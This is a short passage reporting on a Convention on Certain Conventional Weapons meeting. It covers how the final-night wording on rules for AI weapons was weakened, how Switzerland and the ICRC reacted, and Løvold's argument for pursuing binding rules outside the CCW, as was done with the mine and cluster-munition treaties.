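Løvold (2026), a supporter of binding rules, reports in the openly critical *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the wording weakened during the final night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

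The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but the decision doesn't commit them to any particular limit. They could adopt the ICRC's restrictions on targets and places, or only restate existing law, including a rule on doubt that sets no numerical threshold.

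Any single state can still block the outcome in 2028. Løvold thinks governments serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, as other governments did with the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Those treaties didn't need the agreement of the United States or Russia, and neither country joined them.
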